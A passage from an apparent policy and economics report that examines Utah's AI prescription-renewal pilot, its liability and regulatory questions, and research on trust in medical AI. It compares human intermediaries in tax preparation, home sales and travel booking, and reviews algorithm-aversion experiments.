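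The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The office so far had only anecdotal evidence of benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

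A clean record among a few hundred patients can't rule out rare harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a serious harm, the highest true rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is about

*3 / n*

This limit is 1.2 percent for 250 patients and 0.24 percent, or 2,400 people per million, for the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two stages. Reviewing Nolla's first 100 patients could rule out only rates above 3 percent. Even the longer reviews would probably miss a drug interaction that seriously harmed one patient in 5,000.

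Before the launch, Doctronic gave regulators a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 percent of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. Treatments can match even when diagnoses differ because many minor illnesses call for the same care. The study was limited evidence for the pilot because urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

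### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer, and the patient has a serious bleed. Normally the doctor who signed the prescription would be responsible. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI takes on the same responsibility, mainly because nobody has yet asked the courts to decide.

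The patient can sue. Utah gave up its own power to punish unlicensed practice, but the contract preserves all legal remedies for anyone the AI harms. The patient could argue that Doctronic practised medicine negligently, or that its software was a defective product. Either way, they would have to show that the renewal caused the bleed. If the AI had asked about ulcers and the patient hadn't mentioned one, the company would have a good defence, as a doctor would.

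The doctor named on the renewal may also be sued. Utah's promise protects that doctor from professional discipline but not from lawsuits, and it isn't clear what a court would expect of a doctor who allowed their name to be used on a decision they never saw.

Mello's commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. Courts often refuse to enforce such disclaimers in medicine, but a patient who doesn't know that may give up on a claim. Utah closed this gap in its later contract with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. It also required Nolla to submit its terms to the state before launching.

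If Doctronic does owe damages, its insurer may pay. The company has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026), and says this holds the software to a standard comparable to a doctor's. Insurance makes a young company's promise more credible, but it doesn't settle who is at fault, and it pays only within the policy's limits and exclusions. Still, an insurer sold the policy, which is some evidence that liability doesn't have to keep a doctor in the process, at least for low-risk drugs in a small pilot.

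### Pharmacists and the FDA

A pharmacist is the last professional to see the prescription. Doctronic must label each renewal as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer any of them to one of the company's doctors. Pharmacists can also generally decline to fill a prescription they believe is unsafe or invalid. If many did so, they could stop the pilot without a change in the law. One pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) noted that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient asking for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

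Federal regulators have more power but have shown little interest in using it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress has exempted some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can check the reasoning, but a program that replaces the doctor does not easily fit that exemption. Federal law also requires a prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law." A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI qualify as a practitioner if a state authorized it and the FDA approved it, which suggests that its sponsor did not think current law allowed this.

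Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency declined to comment on the pilot because it considered the matter outside its remit, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. It later told Perrone that it had not authorized any AI chatbot. Under different leadership, the FDA could order Doctronic to stop, regardless of what Utah has promised.

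### Doctors' objections and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members said they had learned of the program only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that without that judgment patients can stay on outdated treatment for years.

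The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the AI asks about the matters the board had listed. They also noted that the board's role is advisory. The office has since set up a working group with the board, and it removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, from the list over safety concerns.

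The state's reply that doctors approve each renewal applies only to the first stage, and the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, objected to what comes later. It argued in June that agreement with doctors does not prove an AI is safe to use alone, because the AI might miss important problems that the comparison doesn't capture. It wants independent evidence and clear liability before doctors stop approving each renewal. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If the reviewing doctors have this bias, the 91 percent agreement rate is higher than it would be if they had judged each case independently.

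John Whyte of the American Medical Association similarly told Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can cause real harm when an AI handles enough patients. That is true, but patients are also harmed when they run out of a drug because they can't get an appointment, and most of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The pilot would need to compare both kinds of harm to show whether it is making patients safer.

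Another objection is that the AI has too little information. A patient's own doctor can consult years of notes, while Doctronic relies on the pharmacy database and what the patient types. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to health records, and compared the AI's information with what doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. An urgent-care doctor meeting a patient for the first time may not have the full record either.

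Mello's commentary notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may then find an unrelated problem. Automated renewal could mean fewer of these visits, a harm that error rates wouldn't measure. Doctronic's contract partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician in person or remotely.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing bills, told Perrone that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors earn money from visits prompted by expiring prescriptions, but they usually get nothing for the renewal itself. Renewals take up a lot of their time, so many doctors would gain from handing them over. Doctors' objections also concern specific drugs and safeguards, and the state has accepted some.

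Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants common standards for AI prescribing, which he does not oppose, comparable to the training and exams that doctors go through. He told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch and was mostly taking the company's word.

### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois has taken the opposite approach in mental health care. In August 2025, it enacted a law that forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work.

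Utah lets companies sell mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to an AI and follow rules on data and advertising. According to DevStyler, the state has also approved a third prescription pilot, in which an AI from Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances.

The Illinois ban probably has little effect on people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as therapy. It mostly keeps out companies that would offer AI therapy openly and could be held to a standard.

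### Patients' resistance to medical AI

The best-known experiments on whether patients accept care from software predate modern chatbots. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment. They told some students that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer would, and stated the same accuracy for both, 82 to 85 percent. Forty percent signed up for the doctor and about 26 percent for the computer. Because the offer seemed real to the students, their choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, but the sample was so small that the difference was barely statistically significant.

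In another experiment, 103 Americans considered a $50 stress test that either a person or a machine could perform with 89 percent accuracy. They would pay more to switch from the machine to the person than from the person to the machine. More than 700 others compared two providers with different track records. They strongly favoured the better performer when both were human, but noticeably less so when the better one was a machine.

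The researchers traced much of this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat patients as average cases and overlook how they differ. The resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalized, and when the AI only advised a doctor who made the final decision. In the choice rule, this worry is mostly a matter of trust, and a program could ease it by asking about the patient's other drugs and recent illnesses.

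Later experiments give less reason to expect that people will accept medical AI if a doctor is in charge. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only the label. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought it came from an AI or from a doctor working with one than when they thought it came from a doctor alone. The German bank's customers, by contrast, readily followed a banker working with an AI.

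People's preference for human doctors over AI can be small when they choose between whole services. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson, Woods and colleagues asked 2,472 Americans to choose between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis, and 47 percent chose the AI clinic.

People may trust AI too much when its answers aren't labeled as AI-generated. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave 300 people written answers to medical questions. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from doctors', and rated even its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. Medical advice is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to check even after receiving it, so readers judged the answers by how they sounded.

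None of these participants was waiting for a drug they needed. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* describes an earlier trial that came closer to that situation. An AI prescribed transplant patients a drug to prevent a dangerous complication, and the researchers concluded that both doctors and patients could be receptive to this. Patients who agree to join such a trial are probably more open to AI prescribing than most patients are.

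### Asking a chatbot and taking its prescription

Many people already consult software about their health. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day, and over 230 million a week, were asking ChatGPT about health. Doctronic said in its proposal to Utah that its free chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations and had tens of thousands of users a day.

Demand for the renewal service is much harder to gauge. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts" but gave no number. If the first stage still ended at 250 patients, as in the contract, fewer than 250 people had used the service in seven months. That would be very few compared with the free chatbot's users, even after adjusting for Utah's share of the US population, which is about 1 percent. If the limit was instead 250 prescriptions per drug class,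 the total could be much higher.

Low use of the renewal service wouldn't prove that people distrust it. They need it only when a listed drug runs out, and they must then verify their identity, photograph the bottle and pay. The chatbot, by contrast, is free, anonymous and available to anyone with a question.

Accepting a prescription from an AI also involves a different kind of reliance than asking it for information. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, check it elsewhere or take it to a doctor, so the conversation may lead to a human-mediated visit instead of replacing one. A patient who takes a drug because an AI prescribed it has acted on the AI's judgment. But a prescription also provides legal access to the drug, which information can't, so a patient with two pills left on a Saturday night might accept a renewal from software they would never ask for advice.

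The later stages of Doctronic's program could help separate these motives. Its contract requires it to track how often patients ask for a human doctor once doctors no longer approve renewals in advance. Those patients will already have chosen the AI service, so a high rate would be strong evidence that people want a doctor involved even when the software is legal, cheap and insured.

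## Tax returns, home sales and travel bookings compared

Most of the transactions described so far are still handled by people, but those cases alone can't show why. For example, mortgages, pensions and prescriptions are all hard to judge, but that difficulty can be the reason only if purchases that are easy to judge have tended to lose their human intermediaries. Stock trading lost its intermediaries, but a single case could have other explanations.

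US law lets people file tax returns, buy and sell homes, and book travel without an intermediary, and by the late 1990s they could do much of the work on a computer. More than half of taxpayers still pay a preparer, and about nine in ten home buyers and sellers use an agent, but few people call a travel agent to book a simple flight.

### Tax software and paid preparers

Tax software for home computers went on sale in the 1980s. About half of US taxpayers paid a preparer in the early 1990s, and the share rose as software spread. According to the Tax Policy Center, preparers signed 81.9 million returns in 2006, roughly 59 percent of the total. QOSHE's *How Confident Can You Be In The Person Preparing Your Tax Return?* (2026) reports that more than 85 million taxpayers, or 57 percent, used a preparer in the 2024 fiscal year.

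Professionals' share of electronic returns has declined slowly in recent years. IRS figures in The Progressive Accountant imply that professionals filed 57 percent of them by mid-April 2019. Five years later, the share at the end of the season was 53 percent, according to Bellor's *Tax Pros Close Season Handling 53% of E-filings*. These figures are probably lower than the full-year figure because late filers tend to use professionals. Congress also simplified many returns in 2017 by nearly doubling the standard deduction, so far fewer people now itemize their deductions. But preparers' share is still higher than in the early 1990s.

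Tax software mostly replaced filling in forms by hand among people who do their own returns. Preparers use similar programs themselves, and their clients pay them to collect the facts, interpret the rules and take over a chore.

Clients have little assurance that a tax preparer is competent. GAO's *Paid Preparers*, a report by Congress's auditors, explains that many preparers have no professional credentials and that the IRS generally doesn't test their competence. *Return Preparer Industry Analysis*, by Langetieg, Payne and Vigil, describes standards the IRS adopted in 2010, but federal courts later ruled that the agency had no authority to impose them. In 2014, government investigators posing as taxpayers visited 19 preparers, and 17 calculated the wrong refund. Clients rarely learn of such errors, because the refund usually arrives either way and the IRS audits well under 1 percent of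 returns.

Some preparers save their clients money. Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025) used US returns from 2011 to 2020 to compare what happened to clients who switched preparers. A preparer one standard deviation better than average lowered clients' effective tax rates by 0.5 percentage points, or $400 on an income of $80,000. Better preparers also charged more. Like the Vanguard study, this compares better professionals with worse ones, so it doesn't show how either would do against software. A lower tax bill could also come from more aggressive claims, and the client owes the money if the IRS rejects them.

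Low-income taxpayers use preparers more than other people, especially if they claim the earned income credit, a refundable credit for low-paid workers. The credit has complicated rules about which children count, so help may be worth paying for. But many preparers take their fee out of the refund, so a client owed $4,000 may hardly notice a $250 fee.

### What TurboTax charges for a person

Intuit's TurboTax, the best-selling US tax program, has offered human help since late 2017. TurboTax Live customers can ask a tax expert questions and have the expert review their return, or pay more to have the expert prepare it. Because the software is the same with or without help, the difference in price is almost entirely a charge for the expert. In the 2021 filing season, the list price of the Deluxe version for a federal return was about $60 without help and about $120 with it.

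The extra $60 also bought some protection against mistakes. Intuit promises all customers that it will pay penalties and interest, but not the tax itself, if the software makes a calculation error. It promises Live customers the same if one of its experts makes an error. Someone who misreads a rule and deducts the cost of a family holiday has no claim if they filed alone, but may have one if an expert approved the deduction.

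Live's revenue rose 47 percent in fiscal 2025 (MarketBeat's *Intuit Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*) and another 37 percent in fiscal 2026, when it reached 53 percent of TurboTax revenue (Pulse 2.0's *Intuit*). For fiscal 2027, Intuit expects Live to grow by around 15 percent and TurboTax as a whole by 2 to 3 percent (Quartr's *Intuit (INTU) Q4 2026 earnings summary*). On that forecast, every $100 of TurboTax revenue in 2026 would become about $102.50 the next year. Live's portion would rise from $53 to about $61, while revenue from people filing without an expert would fall from $47 to about $41.50, or 12 percent.

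These are shares of revenue, and Live costs more. If Live customers paid three times as much as the others on average, about 27 percent of customers could supply 53 percent of revenue. Live's share would also rise if customers who wanted cheap software left for a competitor, and there are signs that some did. Estrada (2026) reports that Intuit's priority for fiscal 2027 is to rebuild customer acquisition, even at the expense of revenue growth.

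Some of Live's customers have probably come from local tax offices and would have paid a person anyway. The rest used to file alone, and Live's growth among them is good evidence that people will pay a visible price for help with a task that software already does. Intuit evidently expects this to last. In its fiscal 2026 results, it described its strategy as becoming an "AI-driven expert platform", so it plans to sell its experts along with its AI.

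Live also makes the official figures harder to interpret. The IRS counts a return as professionally prepared if a Live expert prepares and signs it, but as self-prepared if the expert only answers questions. The slow decline in professionals' share since 2019 could therefore partly reflect people moving to a cheaper form of human help.

### Agents, commissions and listings

Home sales have moved further away from self-service than tax returns have. *First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record* (Once, 2026) reports that 90 percent of buyers and a record 92 percent of sellers used an agent in the 2026 survey by the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade association. The share of sales made by owners alone fell from 21 percent in 1985 to a record low of 5 percent in the 2025 survey. Half of those owners already knew the buyer, as Catarevas notes, so only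 2 or 3 percent of sellers sold to a stranger without an agent's help.

Agents often argue that they pay for themselves, but the higher median price of homes sold through agents may partly reflect differences in the properties and buyers. Florida Realtors' *FSBOs Reach All-Time Low* (2025) reports a median of $425,000 for homes sold through agents and $360,000 for homes sold by their owners. It also notes that owners are more likely to be selling cheap mobile homes or rural property. Inman's *Share Of First-Time Homebuyers Falls To Lowest Point Ever* (2025) reports that 30 percent of owners who sold without an agent did so mainly because the buyer was a relative, friend or neighbor, and a parent selling to a daughter may not want the highest price.

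Until 2024 the seller usually paid both agents, a total of 5 or 6 percent of the price. The seller's agent advertised the buyer's agent's share on the local multiple listing service (MLS), the database in which agents share homes for sale. The Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026) calls these commissions "coupled" and says they left no substantial variation in what agents charged. The buyer never saw a bill, as with the commissions that lenders pay British mortgage brokers. A buyer who did without an agent had no obvious way to claim that agent's share.

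Home listings with low commissions took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all, according to research cited in *Commissions and Omissions*, a Federal Reserve study (Banerjee and Paciorek, 2025). This suggests that buyers' agents steered clients away from them. Brokerages that charged less also got less cooperation from agents at the large firms. A seller could lawfully save $10,000 on a $500,000 house by hiring a discount broker, but might lose more than that if fewer buyers came to see it.

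Banerjee and Paciorek examined more than 45 million listings and found that the average rate offered to buyers' agents fell only from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to 2.7 percent, even though Zillow and similar websites let buyers search for homes without an agent. Rising house prices could account for more than half of that decline, since agents can accept a lower percentage of a larger sum. Real median house prices almost doubled over the period, so the buyer's agent on a typical sale now earns nearly 80 percent more in real terms. Agents as a group may not have become much richer, because higher earnings per sale attract more agents, who then each sell fewer homes.

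### Commissions after the 2024 settlement

Home sellers sued the National Association of Realtors (NAR) and several brokerages, arguing that NAR's commission rules encouraged agents to collude. In March 2024 NAR agreed to pay $418 million and change the rules. Under the new rules, which took effect that August, agents can't advertise a buyer's agent's commission on a multiple listing service, sellers don't have to offer one, and buyers must sign an agreement that states what their agent will earn.

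Some economists expected a large effect. Banerjee and Paciorek cite a model in which separating the two commissions and letting the market set them would cut commissions by at least half. In *Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying* (2024), Grochulski and Wang estimate that fees based on agents' costs would benefit society by nearly $40 billion a year. In their model, buyers' agents earn more than their work costs, and buyers view too many homes because showings are free to them.

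Commissions have barely changed so far. The brokerage Redfin found that buyers' agents earned an average of 2.36 percent in the third quarter of 2024, when the new rules took effect, and 2.42 percent a year later, about the same as before the settlement (*The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly*, 2025). On a $425,000 home, 2.42 percent is roughly $10,300. Agents have cut their rates somewhat on more expensive homes. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the average on homes between $500,000 and $1 million fell from 2.42 percent in early 2023 to 2.29 percent in early 2025.

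Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025) gives one contrary figure, a drop in total commissions from 5.64 to 4.96 percent in the months after the change. But the trade publication behind that figure later found that commissions weren't falling. Real Estate News (2026) describes a survey of 223 housing counselors, who advise many first-time buyers, that also found little change in fees a year after the new rules.

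Buyers' use of agents has not changed much either. *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents* (Burdick, 2025) describes a study by Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang, who found that the share of buyers without an agent rose by about 1.7 percent after the settlement. Discount brokerages gained almost no market share, while agents with at least five years' experience gained some. When people had to consider an agent's cost, more of them seem to have looked for a better agent than for a cheaper one.

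This is a weaker test of demand than it might appear, because many sellers still cover some or all of the buyer's agent's fee. Redfin notes that a slow market has given buyers more bargaining power, which they can use to ask the seller to keep paying. A buyer without an agent can ask for a lower price instead, but has to negotiate it alone. Habit may matter too. Banerjee and Paciorek found that about half of the listings around New York offered exactly 2 percent, while 3 percent was still the most common rate nationally. Some states had required written agreements with buyers since the 1990s, with no measurable effect on the rates sellers advertised.

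### Companies that buy homes instantly

Instant buyers, or iBuyers, tried a more radical way of automating home sales. An owner entered details of a house on a website, software estimated its value, and the company made a cash offer within hours. If the owner accepted, the company bought the house and resold it. Opendoor started the business in 2014, and Zillow joined in 2018 with Zillow Offers.

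*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found real demand for these purchases among sellers. In Phoenix, iBuyers' share of home sales grew from under 1 percent in 2015 to about 6 percent in 2018. Sellers accepted 3.6 percent less than similar homes in the same zip code fetched, or about $9,000, and paid fees at least as high as an agent's. They paid extra for the automated option mainly because it was fast, sparing them a wait of around 90 days for a buyer. The companies resold the houses for about 5 percent more than they had paid.

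Pricing was the difficulty. Suppose the software values two houses at $300,000 because they have the same size, age and location. One has a fine view and is worth $320,000, while the other stands next to a derelict building and is worth $280,000. The company offers about $289,000 for each, a discount of 3.6 percent. The first owner refuses unless desperate to move, the second accepts, and the company loses about $9,000 on the second house. Economists call this adverse selection. Owners know things about their homes that are missing from the software's data, so those who accept an offer tend to be the ones whose homes are worth less than the software's estimate.

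The companies responded by avoiding homes that were hard to value. They bought nothing in the hardest-to-price quarter of the market, and nothing with less than a 20 percent chance of selling within three months. Basic facts about a house and its location explained over 80 percent of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' deals, compared with 68 percent for other sales.

Buchak and colleagues then modeled the market to see what limited iBuyers' business. In the model, if iBuyers couldn't tell good homes from bad ones that look the same on paper, their market share would fall from roughly 5 percent to just over 1 percent. A slow iBuyer with perfect information would have a share near zero, because sellers are paying for speed. Even with perfect technology, iBuyers would handle only about 20 percent of sales, because a house costs money to maintain and gives nobody a place to live while it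 sits empty between owners, however accurately software has priced it. In a later version of the abstract, they suggest that dealers are more common in the car trade because cars are more alike, easier to price and easier to move to buyers.

Zillow closed Zillow Offers in November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by about $300 million in one quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed volatile house prices. Stanford GSB reports that Amit Seru, one of the study's researchers, was not surprised. But adverse selection is a different problem from volatility. A company can value every house correctly on the day it buys and still lose money if the market falls before it sells. Zillow had also raised its offers that year to buy more homes. The study does more to explain why the business would always be limited than to explain the timing of Zillow's losses.

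Neither problem has much to do with sellers wanting a human agent. iBuyers also did less to remove agents than they suggested on their websites, because they resold their houses through the usual listings, where most buyers had an agent.

### How travel agents lost the airline ticket

Travel agents were once paid much like real estate agents. In the early 1990s they sold most US airline tickets, and the airline paid them 10 percent of the fare. Travelers paid nothing extra for the help, so they had little reason to call the airline directly.

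The airlines phased out standard commissions to travel agents between 1995 and 2002. Delta capped the commission on a domestic round trip at $50 in February 1995, and its main competitors quickly followed. They cut the rate to 8 percent in 1997 and 5 percent in 1999. In March 2002 Delta stopped paying a standard commission, and the others followed again. Agents began charging travelers a fee, often $20 to $40 a ticket, as people were getting used to booking for themselves on Expedia and Travelocity, which both opened in 1996.

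The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and about 74,000 in 2014, a fall of 40 percent, even though Americans were flying more. Airline commission cuts and booking websites arrived around the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The first commission cap came before online booking was practical and put few agents out of business by itself. Online booking would probably have spread more slowly if customers could still have used an agent for free. The attacks of September 2001 also reduced travel for a time.

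Airlines could cut travel agents' commissions because a handful of airlines controlled most flights. An agent might steer a client away from one airline that had cut its commission, but not from all of them. A family selling its house lacks that power because it sells only one house, once in a decade or so. If it offers buyers' agents less than its neighbors do, those agents can show their clients the neighbors' houses instead.

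Travel agents still sell many of the trips that are harder to arrange, such as cruises, package tours, honeymoons, group trips and journeys with several stops. A cruise customer has to choose a ship, a cabin and excursions, and may not know that a particular cabin is under the disco. But cruise lines also kept paying agents commissions, usually 10 percent or more, so customers may have used agents because cruises are complicated, because the advice seemed free, or both. Business travel is better evidence that some customers value the service itself, since many companies pay agencies directly to enforce travel policies and rebook employees stranded late at night.

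Most people who book a flight online still use an intermediary, but it is now a website such as Expedia instead of a human agent.

### Comparing the three

| | Tax return | Home sale | Simple flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved today | 57% of filers pay a preparer | About 90% of buyers and sellers use an agent | Usually none |
| Stakes | Often a refund of a few thousand dollars | Most households' largest asset | A few hundred dollars |
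| Frequency | Every year | About once a decade for owners | Up to several times a year |
| Judging quality | Hard, since few errors come to light | Hard, since nobody sees what another agent would have got | Easy, since price and times are on the screen |
| Who pays the intermediary | The filer, sometimes out of the refund | Usually the seller, for both agents | The airline until 2002, then the traveler |
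| Who bears errors | The filer owes the tax, though a preparer may cover penalties | Mostly the buyer or seller | The traveler, with 24 hours to cancel most bookings |

None of the three transactions legally requires a human intermediary, so such a requirement can't explain the differences between them. How rarely people make each transaction doesn't explain the differences well either. People file taxes every year and could learn to do it themselves, yet more than half pay someone.

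Hidden prices probably matter a great deal for homes, and travelers stopped using agents for flights once they had to pay them directly. But a hidden price isn't always necessary, since TurboTax Live's customers can see exactly what an expert costs and still buy the help. High stakes and the difficulty of judging a purchase both fit all three cases. These cases can't separate the two factors, because the cheap purchase is also the easy one to check. Cruises can't separate them either, because they are both more expensive than most flights and harder to judge.

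Responsibility for errors explains the three cases least well. Real estate agents are more widely used than tax preparers or travel agents, yet they bear very little of the cost of a bad price. If an agent earning 2.5 percent persuades an owner to accept $10,000 too little, the owner loses $9,750 and the agent loses $250. An owner can sue an agent for negligence or dishonesty, but a disappointing price is rarely enough to prove either.

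## How far regulation, trust, liability and preference each explain the pattern

Regulation explains a few of the cases almost completely and the rest hardly at all. Trust, liability and preference probably matter in more cases, but the evidence for them is weaker because few services are sold both with and without a person.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "yes" means a cause helps keep a person involved, or did until the date given, and "no" means it does little. An entry is "shown" if a rule change, a price or a comparison supports it and other explanations are hard to find. It is "suggested" if the evidence fits but another explanation fits too, and "untested" if nobody has separated that cause from the others. For doctor visits, the question is why patients go in person, so trust and liability mostly don't arise.

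| Case | Regulation | Trust | Liability | Preference | Quality gap | Sellers' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | No, shown | No, suggested | Untested | No, shown | No, shown | Yes until 1999, suggested |
| Investment advice | No, shown | Yes, suggested | No, suggested | Yes, suggested | Yes, shown | Yes, suggested |
| US mortgages | No, shown | No, suggested | Untested | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested |
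| British mortgages | Yes until 2025, shown | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested | Untested | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested |
| Australian mortgages | No, shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes, suggested |
| Mental health visits | Yes until 2020, shown | Not at issue | Not at issue | Yes, suggested | No, suggested | Untested |
| Other doctor visits | No, shown | Not at issue | Not at issue | Yes, suggested | Yes, shown | Yes, suggested |
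| Prescriptions | Yes, shown | Yes, suggested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Tax returns | No, shown | Untested | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested |
| Home sales | No, shown | Untested | No, suggested | Untested | Yes, suggested | Yes, suggested |
| Simple flights | No, shown | No, suggested | Untested | No, suggested | No, suggested | Yes until 2002, suggested |

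Every "yes, shown" entry falls under regulation or the quality gap, partly because those two are the easiest to test. Rule changes have known dates, and anyone can check whether a robo-advisor offers estate planning, but nobody can observe how much of a client's fee pays for reassurance.

### Contested grades

The "yes" for Britain under regulation applies to advice, not to the use of brokers. Repealing the 2014 rule has had little effect so far, but that doesn't prove the rule had stopped mattering, because lenders who fear complaints may keep giving advice that the law no longer requires. Firms can choose how quickly to act on a repeal, even where the original requirement brought people into transactions within a year.

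In investment advice, the evidence shows a quality gap because most automated services leave out whole parts of an advisor's job, however well they manage a portfolio. The evidence only suggests that clients prefer a human, because the German bank's customers paid nothing extra for the banker and all the Vanguard clients had an advisor.

Sellers' incentives are a plausible explanation in almost every market, but they have not been proven to be the cause in any. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that most advisors invest their own money the way they advise clients to. They trade often, chase returns, diversify too little and prefer expensive, actively managed funds. Many apparently believe their own advice, even when it looks like a conflict of interest, so changing how they are paid might not change what they recommend. Firms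 may still keep human advisors because they bring in more revenue than software does.

The evidence on liability has the most gaps because firms usually sell human help and a guarantee together. TurboTax, for example, charges a single price for an expert's help and the guarantee that comes with it, so the price doesn't show how much customers value each. A firm could measure the guarantee's value by offering some customers an automated service with a guarantee and others the same service without one.

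### Experiments before modern chatbots

The results of three well-known sets of experiments from 2015 to 2019 seem to conflict on whether people avoid algorithms. Most of the algorithms in these experiments were simple statistical models that participants knew only from a short description.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with about 2,400 people. Participants forecast either MBA students' performance from their applications or US states' rank by number of airline passengers. In most of the studies, some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were their own in four studies and someone else's in the fifth.

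People's forecasting errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent larger for the states. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, generally even if they had seen it beat the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

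Lost trust doesn't explain everything, because most participants who were equally confident in the algorithm and the human still bet on the human. This could reflect a preference for people or, since the human was usually the participant, attachment to their own judgment. Participants who bet on themselves are more like an investor who picks shares alone instead of using a robo-advisor than one who pays a broker. The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), which showed that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

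Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency among people who hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The researchers measured

*weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds. It was the average guess of earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

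The gap was similar when participants predicted song rankings or romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, and on average the academics expected people to favor human advice.

In another experiment with the airline task, 88 percent of participants bet on the model over another participant and 66 percent bet on it over themselves, all without having seen any forecasts. This largely reconciles the two papers, since people seem to start out favoring the algorithm and lose confidence when they see it err.

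But the human advisors in these experiments were mostly other amateurs. Someone who prefers a statistical model to a stranger's guess might still prefer a doctor to the model. Professionals were also less receptive than the public. Seventy US national security specialists gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. If lenders and clinics let their own experts decide whether to adopt software, the experts may undervalue it even when customers would not.

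Attitudes also depend on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe a test of online ads offering advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent of people clicked on the human's ad and 0.5 percent on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8 and 1.6 percent, which Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) treats as no difference. The ads ran on Facebook, whose software helps decide who sees each ad, so the audiences may have differed. Clicking is also free. Still, people who strongly disliked automated financial advice would probably have clicked on the algorithm's ad less often.

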